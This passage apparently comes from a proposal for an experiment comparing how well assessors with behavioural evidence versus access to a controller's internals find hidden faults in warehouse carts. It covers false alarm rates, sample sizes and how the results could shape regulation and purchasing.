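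Assessors would report a fault by naming conditions in which the cart would do something unacceptable, and the researchers would run the cart in those conditions to check. The check matters because hidden faults may be rare. If 50 controllers out of 1,000 have one, and assessors flag 60% of the faulty controllers and 10% of the sound ones, they raise 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Running the cart would show which alarms were correct, and the time this took would count against the group that raised them. A second panel, which doesn't know which group found what, would judge whether each confirmed behaviour is unacceptable and whether the original specification had missed it.

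The main score would be the number of confirmed faults that assessors caught and that the specification and original tests missed. If assessors with behavioural evidence alone caught 30% of these faults and assessors with access to the workings caught 50%, researchers would need about 90 independent judgements of faulty controllers in each group to detect the difference reliably. They would need more if each person judged several controllers, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. Coding agents could run a first round cheaply, and people could then repeat the comparisons that looked most informative.

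If the second group clearly did better, a regulator would have good reason to demand access to a controller's workings even when the tests and proofs are excellent. If the first group did as well or better, the warehouse company should buy whichever cart has the better record and spend the price difference on testing. If the placebo group matched the second, the benefit would have come from closer scrutiny, which a checklist might achieve at lower cost.
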